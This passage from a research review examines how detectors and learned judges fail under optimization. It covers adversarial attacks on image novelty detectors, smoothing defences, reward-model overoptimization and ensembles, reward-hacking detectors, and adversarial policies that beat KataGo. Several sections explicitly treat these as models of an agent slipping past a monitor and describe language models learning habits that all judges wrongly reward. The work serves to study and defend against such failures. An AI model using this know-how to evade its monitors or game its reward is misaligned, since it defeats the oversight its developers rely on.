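| GradNorm | 55.1 (16) | 50.1 (16) |

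The correlation between the detectors' rankings on natural novelty and under attack is about 0.45 across all 16. It depends entirely on the four with the lowest natural scores, three of which also came last under attack. Among the other twelve, the correlation is zero, so natural rank did not predict rank under attack for detectors that were reasonably good at natural novelty. The differences under attack are small, and Gursoy and Mansard advise caution about gaps of one or two points.

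Gursoy and Mansard also concede that TriScore does not withstand an attacker who knows how it works, a problem they treat as out of scope. Images they built to evade TriScore often evaded several of the other detectors without further adjustment. The table's ranking of detectors under attack therefore holds only for an attacker who does not take the detector into account.

### Smoothing the detector's score

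Another defence scores several noisy copies of each image and leaves the network unchanged. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduced ROSS, a detector that adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median of their scores. An alteration that fools the detector on the original image may not fool it on most of the noisy copies. ROSS also measures how much the 25 scores vary, because scores tend to be less stable on novel images, and gives a bonus to images that look familiar and score consistently.

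On CIFAR-10 with an eight-step limit, attacks that made novel images look familiar cut the AUROC of the GEN score to 3.5. Adding ROSS to GEN raised it to 54.3. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC under attack was 5.9 with GEN alone and 43.9 with ROSS added. These gains are large, but they only bring the detector to roughly the level of random guessing, which is an AUROC of 50.

The amount of noise determines how much natural performance the designer gives up. These are the results for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, where the attacks again try to produce misses:

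| Noise level | Natural AUROC | Two-step limit | Eight-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

A developer who chose the noise level by its score on a natural benchmark would pick the lowest one, which does worst against the eight-step attack. The best level also depends on how strong an attack the developer expects, and a natural benchmark provides no information about that.

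Stoica and colleagues also found that a defence can help against attacks that cause false alarms but hurt against attacks that cause misses. PRO, one of the detectors in the TriScore comparison, nudges each image to lower its score and uses the lowered score. With a four-step limit on CIFAR-100, adding PRO to a detector called fDBD raised AUROC from 32.9 to 38.8 against false-alarm attacks but lowered it from 30.4 to 28.4 against attacks that cause misses.

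The main ROSS results fall between adaptive and non-adaptive, since the attacks target the score that ROSS smooths but not the smoothing itself. Stoica and colleagues briefly tried attacking ROSS directly, using five noisy copies and a four-step limit, but this left AUROC about three points higher than attacking the underlying score. They argue that with little noise, the underlying score already guides an attack most precisely. But an attacker who knows about the smoothing can always ignore it and use the simpler attack, so the direct search was not the best one available, and a better one might lower the scores further. ALOE also looked strong until other researchers tested it with larger changes.

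### Whether resistance to search helps ordinary performance

Robustness to attacks has not reliably predicted performance on natural inputs either. In Taori and colleagues' tests of image classifiers, robustness to attacks or artificial noise had little relationship to performance on ordinary photographs.

Similarly, training detectors to resist attack often lowers their natural performance. Chen and colleagues trained a network on altered familiar images, without any outliers. On CIFAR-10 this raised AUROC under attack from the baseline's 10 to 67, but lowered natural AUROC from 91.6 to 87.2. ALOE avoided this loss, at least when the images were altered in one step. With eight steps, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that robust training usually lowered natural performance considerably. ATD was the least affected, but still scored about five points below the best natural detector on CIFAR-10.

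In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They hired people to find injuries it missed, with help from a software tool, and then trained it on those misses. A person with the tool needed about 13 minutes to find a miss before this training and about 26 minutes after it. The classifier's performance on ordinary text did not change.

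A benchmark of ordinary text would therefore have recorded no progress, although misses took twice as long to find. The classifier was still far from safe, since a person working at these rates would find about 18 misses in an eight-hour day, down from 37. Doubling the time needed to find each miss may be enough to deter a casual opponent, but it would do little to stop a program that can try many thousands of candidates an hour.

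### Tiny pixel changes as a model of a capable agent

One can object that pixel attacks have little to do with AI safety. An agent trying to get something past a monitor could seldom control the exact value of every pixel a camera records. It would change what is in front of the camera, as the Soviets do when they repaint a tank, or choose a different plan. An optimiser pursuing some other goal would have no reason to look for pixel patterns at all. On this view, pixel attacks exploit a quirk of image networks, and a detector could fail on them and still be good enough for the cases that matter.

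Fort's results give this objection some support. His network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so he enlarged the 32 by 32 CIFAR images and let the search alter the enlarged versions, which gave it 442,368 numbers to adjust. When the search could alter only the small originals, it had 3,072. At the same one-step limit, the Mahalanobis detector scored 41.3 under attack when the search could alter the enlarged images and 93.1 when it could alter only the originals. Relative Mahalanobis distance was far ahead in the first case but slightly behind in the second, at 90.1, although Fort used only 32 images for the comparison. How weak a detector is and which detector is best therefore both depend on how finely the opponent can control the input.

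Attacks also did less damage when the attacker could not see inside the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked seven other detectors and tested ATD on the resulting images. Its AUROC fell from 94.3 to 86.5 at worst, compared with 69.3 when they attacked it directly. Stoica and colleagues likewise report that attackers without access to the network's internals could not reliably degrade ROSS within the eight-step limit. An agent that cannot inspect its monitor would be closer to the position of these attackers, unless it could try inputs repeatedly and learn from which ones the monitor flagged.

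But an opponent who cannot adjust pixels usually has other freedoms that the tests forbid. The limit on pixel changes keeps the altered image close to one the detector already handled correctly, while an agent that chooses among objects, scenes or plans can move much further. The unaltered photographs of ImageNet-O were enough to defeat the baseline detector, so removing pixel attacks would not remove the weakness to search.

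A detector that fails against tiny changes to its input will also fail against an agent that can write files or images directly, because the agent can make those changes. The failure may not carry over to an agent that can act only on the physical world. Passing the pixel test establishes less, because the test covers only a small part of what either agent could try, and the history of ALOE shows that raising the limit on the size of the changes can undo the result.

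Stoica and colleagues leave changes to an image's meaning for future work, and few of these studies attempt them, because a person has to judge each result when the searcher may change the object or the scene, as with any red team's inputs. When the changes are tiny, the tester already knows that a novel image is still novel. Ziegler and colleagues paid people to make such judgements, which is part of why they report their result in minutes per miss and not as an AUROC.

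## How learned evaluators fare under optimization

In the studies of image detectors, someone deliberately tried to defeat the detector. Many AI systems face a milder pressure throughout training, because developers adjust them to score well with a learned judge. If that pressure alone leads a system to outputs that the judge scores incorrectly, ordinary training produces inputs to the judge that behave like adversarial ones.

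Researchers have studied learned evaluators under optimization most closely with reward models, which judge the outputs of language models. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and train the reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model learned from answers that the language model gave before this training, so as training continues, the answers it scores become less and less like the ones it learned from. The language model's training causes this shift, like the auto-induced shift in Krueger and colleagues' recommender, and also steers it towards answers that score well.

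### A gold judge and a learned proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a system can optimize against a learned evaluator before its answers get worse. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

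They used two optimization methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far optimization had moved the language model, they used KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely that model is to give the answer than the starting model was. It is zero if the two models behave identically. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting model's average gold score be zero. The average gold score then followed these curves:

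best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the losses build up. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n selection. The curve peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where the score is α²/4β = 1, and falls back to zero at d = 4:

| Answers per question (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
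| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy's score rises with every row of the table, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to zero at about d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000. It still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they already had. However, the curves describe averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100 answers it picked a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the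 gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model is evidently an imperfect substitute for people, and the researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The true score then rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so harder selection does not lower it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this account,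 over-optimization is largely a failure on novel inputs that nobody chose in order to fool the proxy.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. With GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for the truth, the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Discouraging long answers did not remove the over-optimization.

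### Disagreement among judges as a novelty detector

If over-optimization comes from unfamiliar answers, a novelty detector might catch it. One possible detector measures disagreement among several reward models trained on the same preferences. The models should agree on familiar answers but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, disagreement among a KWIK learner's remaining rules triggers a request for a label.

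Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data, then combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple λ of the variance from the mean.

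Suppose the five proxies score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.1 against 1.0, because one proxy scores it 3.0. Its lowest score is 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the first answer. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for disagreement reduces the second answer's score to about 0.63, while the first answer's stays near 1.0. Ranking by the lowest score or by the penalized mean therefore favors the first answer, while ranking by the plain mean favors the second.

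With best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimization under either cautious rule, but using the ensemble's mean score led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles also improved the final gold score over a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

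Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained language models in five runs each. The 25 models' accuracies on ordinary test data typically varied by about a percentage point or less, but optimizing against one of the models made them disagree more. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

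Learned evaluators with equal scores on familiar data behaved very differently under optimization, which makes it difficult to choose one by its benchmark score. Ensembles benefit from these differences because they detect disagreement among their members. On a summarization task, answers chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the starting model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single model.

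However, the ensembles did not stop every kind of exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits the language models acquired because all the judges rewarded them. A model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few errors.

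Ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If five judges have each learned that longer summaries are slightly better, even the lowest of their five scores rises as the summary grows to an absurd length. Disagreement may therefore detect a mildly unfamiliar answer and miss an extremely unfamiliar one, the reverse of what a novelty detector should do. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states that disagreement can reveal errors specific to one judge but not an error that all of them share.

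The two sets of results are compatible. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, much of the damage came from errors specific to one proxy, which disagreement within an ensemble can reveal, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors that the judges shared. Eisenstein and colleagues also had no gold model, so they scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. They found more over-optimization when they used a separate language model that had not seen those preferences. A developer who checks an ensemble against a similar judge may therefore miss the same errors as the ensemble.

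### Recent detectors and bounds

Several newer methods use the reward model's internal representations to detect unfamiliar answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, then uses Mahalanobis distance in the resulting representation to flag answers that exploit the reward model as outliers. Like Feng and colleagues' detector, it could miss exploits that rely on a feature that never affected preferences in the training data, because the representation may not capture that feature.

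Another approach is to search for exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly, and a second, the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then suppresses the reward for suspicious answers while the language model trains. *IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward into a legitimate part and an exploitable part. One of its remedies caps the exploitable part and raises a penalty whenever the language model exceeds the cap. In both methods the detector's output influences training, so the language model has some incentive to find exploits that the detector misses.

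Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. In their model, where true quality follows a normal distribution, the average gain is at most

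σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data provide no basis for preferring any others. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a given question, and the best of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2 ln N) above average. If one answer in a hundred is relevant, the gain from 30,000 comparisons is at most about 3.6σ, and a KL divergence above 6.4 cannot raise this limit. The amount of optimization the data can support grows very slowly, since ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit on the gain only to about 4.2σ and the useful KL divergence to 8.7.

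Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. Curves in √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. The results support slow growth but do not establish its exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted prepared answers rather than training a language model by reinforcement learning.

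This bound is less reassuring for safety because it assumes a normal distribution. Under that assumption, disasters are so rare that limiting KL divergence also limits the average harm. In general it does not, because KL divergence is an average and permits large increases in the probability of rare outcomes. Suppose the starting model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times, and the optimized model gives one once in ten. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only about 1.75, less than that of best-of-n selection with n = 20. A quantilizer would rule this out, because its 1/q bound caps the increase in probability for every answer.

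A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, concludes that developers need both limits on optimization and better reward models. Even a better reward model fails under enough optimization, and limiting optimization does not fix an unreliable one. Researchers can now delay over-optimization and sometimes detect it, but the methods here are not guaranteed to detect errors that a reward model shares with its detector.

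### Superhuman Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

The over-optimization studies use ordinary training, with no deliberate opponent. Research on Go adds an opponent, but one that cannot adjust pixels, the freedom that made the image attacks look artificial. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" per move. The network learned mostly by playing against itself.

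Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While choosing moves, it could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's weights. It could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. With a hand-written rule about when to pass, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this opponent. The researchers then trained a second opponent against the patched version, using 14% of KataGo's training computation. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched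 KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

The second opponent loses to amateur players, so it beats KataGo by exploiting mistakes rather than by playing well. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games online against a top-ranked KataGo bot. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so a detector that relied on the network's confidence would have treated these positions as safe.

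In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that show the attack in progress. Wang and colleagues report in *Adversarial policies in Go* that a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, even without search. But when they trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits of search, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

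Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second was their own nine-round training, in which the program learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the improved program. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

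| Defended program | Opponent | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Further-trained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Final opponent of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
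| After nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Further-trained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid it to recapture. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and from the December ring attack to the training data, but the researchers' next opponent still beat the May 2024 network, the newest in the study, in more than half of games. These win rates may not hold for later versions.

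The defences had some effect. According to *Beyond the Board*, the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65% at 4,096. The separately trained opponent in the table almost never beat the program from the nine-round contest once that program searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences make attacks harder but not impossible. They found it easy to defend against any fixed attack but much harder to defend against a new one, even another kind of ring. People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but the networks do not seem to generalise from one to the next.

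Architecture may make some difference, but it seems to be small. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also tested how a program that mixes the two kinds of network handles the ring attack, and Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid is more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, because a program that only plays against itself has little reason to explore positions that its own style of play never produces.

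These results count against the strong version of the natural-shift view. Few systems have a better record against ordinary opponents than KataGo, but that record did not show how it would fare against an opponent trained to beat it. However, KataGo is not a novelty detector, and nobody trained it to recognise unfamiliar positions and refer them to a person. A detector that did not depend on KataGo's estimates might easily flag the ring positions, at least until an opponent learned to evade it.

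### Whether failures grow gradually or appear suddenly

If failures grow gradually as optimization increases, results from mild cases could warn developers about stronger ones. Gao and colleagues' curves are the best evidence for this. Their constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and curves fitted to results under light optimization predicted results under heavier optimization well. In that case, natural-shift results could at least help with mild cases, where an answer is only a little unlike the training data.

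Evidence is mixed on whether a judge's score on ordinary data predicts its behaviour under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would do equally well after best-of-n selection, regardless of their size or amount of training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence against this in a study of 25 models. In these studies, a judge's behaviour under a small amount of optimization was a more reliable predictor when measured with a separate judge that the optimization did not use. Such a test is closer to a weak red-team test than to a natural-shift benchmark.

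A smooth average can also hide sudden failures. Suppose the proxy picks good answers to each question up to some value of n and terrible ones beyond it, with the value differing between questions. The average over a thousand questions would decline gradually even though each failure was abrupt. This hardly matters for average quality, but it matters a great deal if one bad answer can cause a disaster. In KataGo's case, the opponent's win rate fell gradually as KataGo searched more, and was still 82% at a million visits, but within a single game KataGo's collapse was usually sudden.

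Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their curves to systems that actively manipulate the judge. The language models they tested were too weak to do this, and the researchers think manipulation may cause abrupt changes. They also mention earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that found sudden transitions in some reinforcement-learning environments.

Reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting model than best-of-n selection can. Coste and colleagues reached a KL divergence of about 8.4 with 12,500 answers per question, while some of their reinforcement-learning runs passed 150. Selection would need roughly 10⁶⁵ answers per question to get that far. As Gao and colleagues stress, KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because much of the change under reinforcement learning may be unrelated to the reward. Even so, tests that sample from the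 starting model cannot be expected to find the answers that long training may eventually produce.
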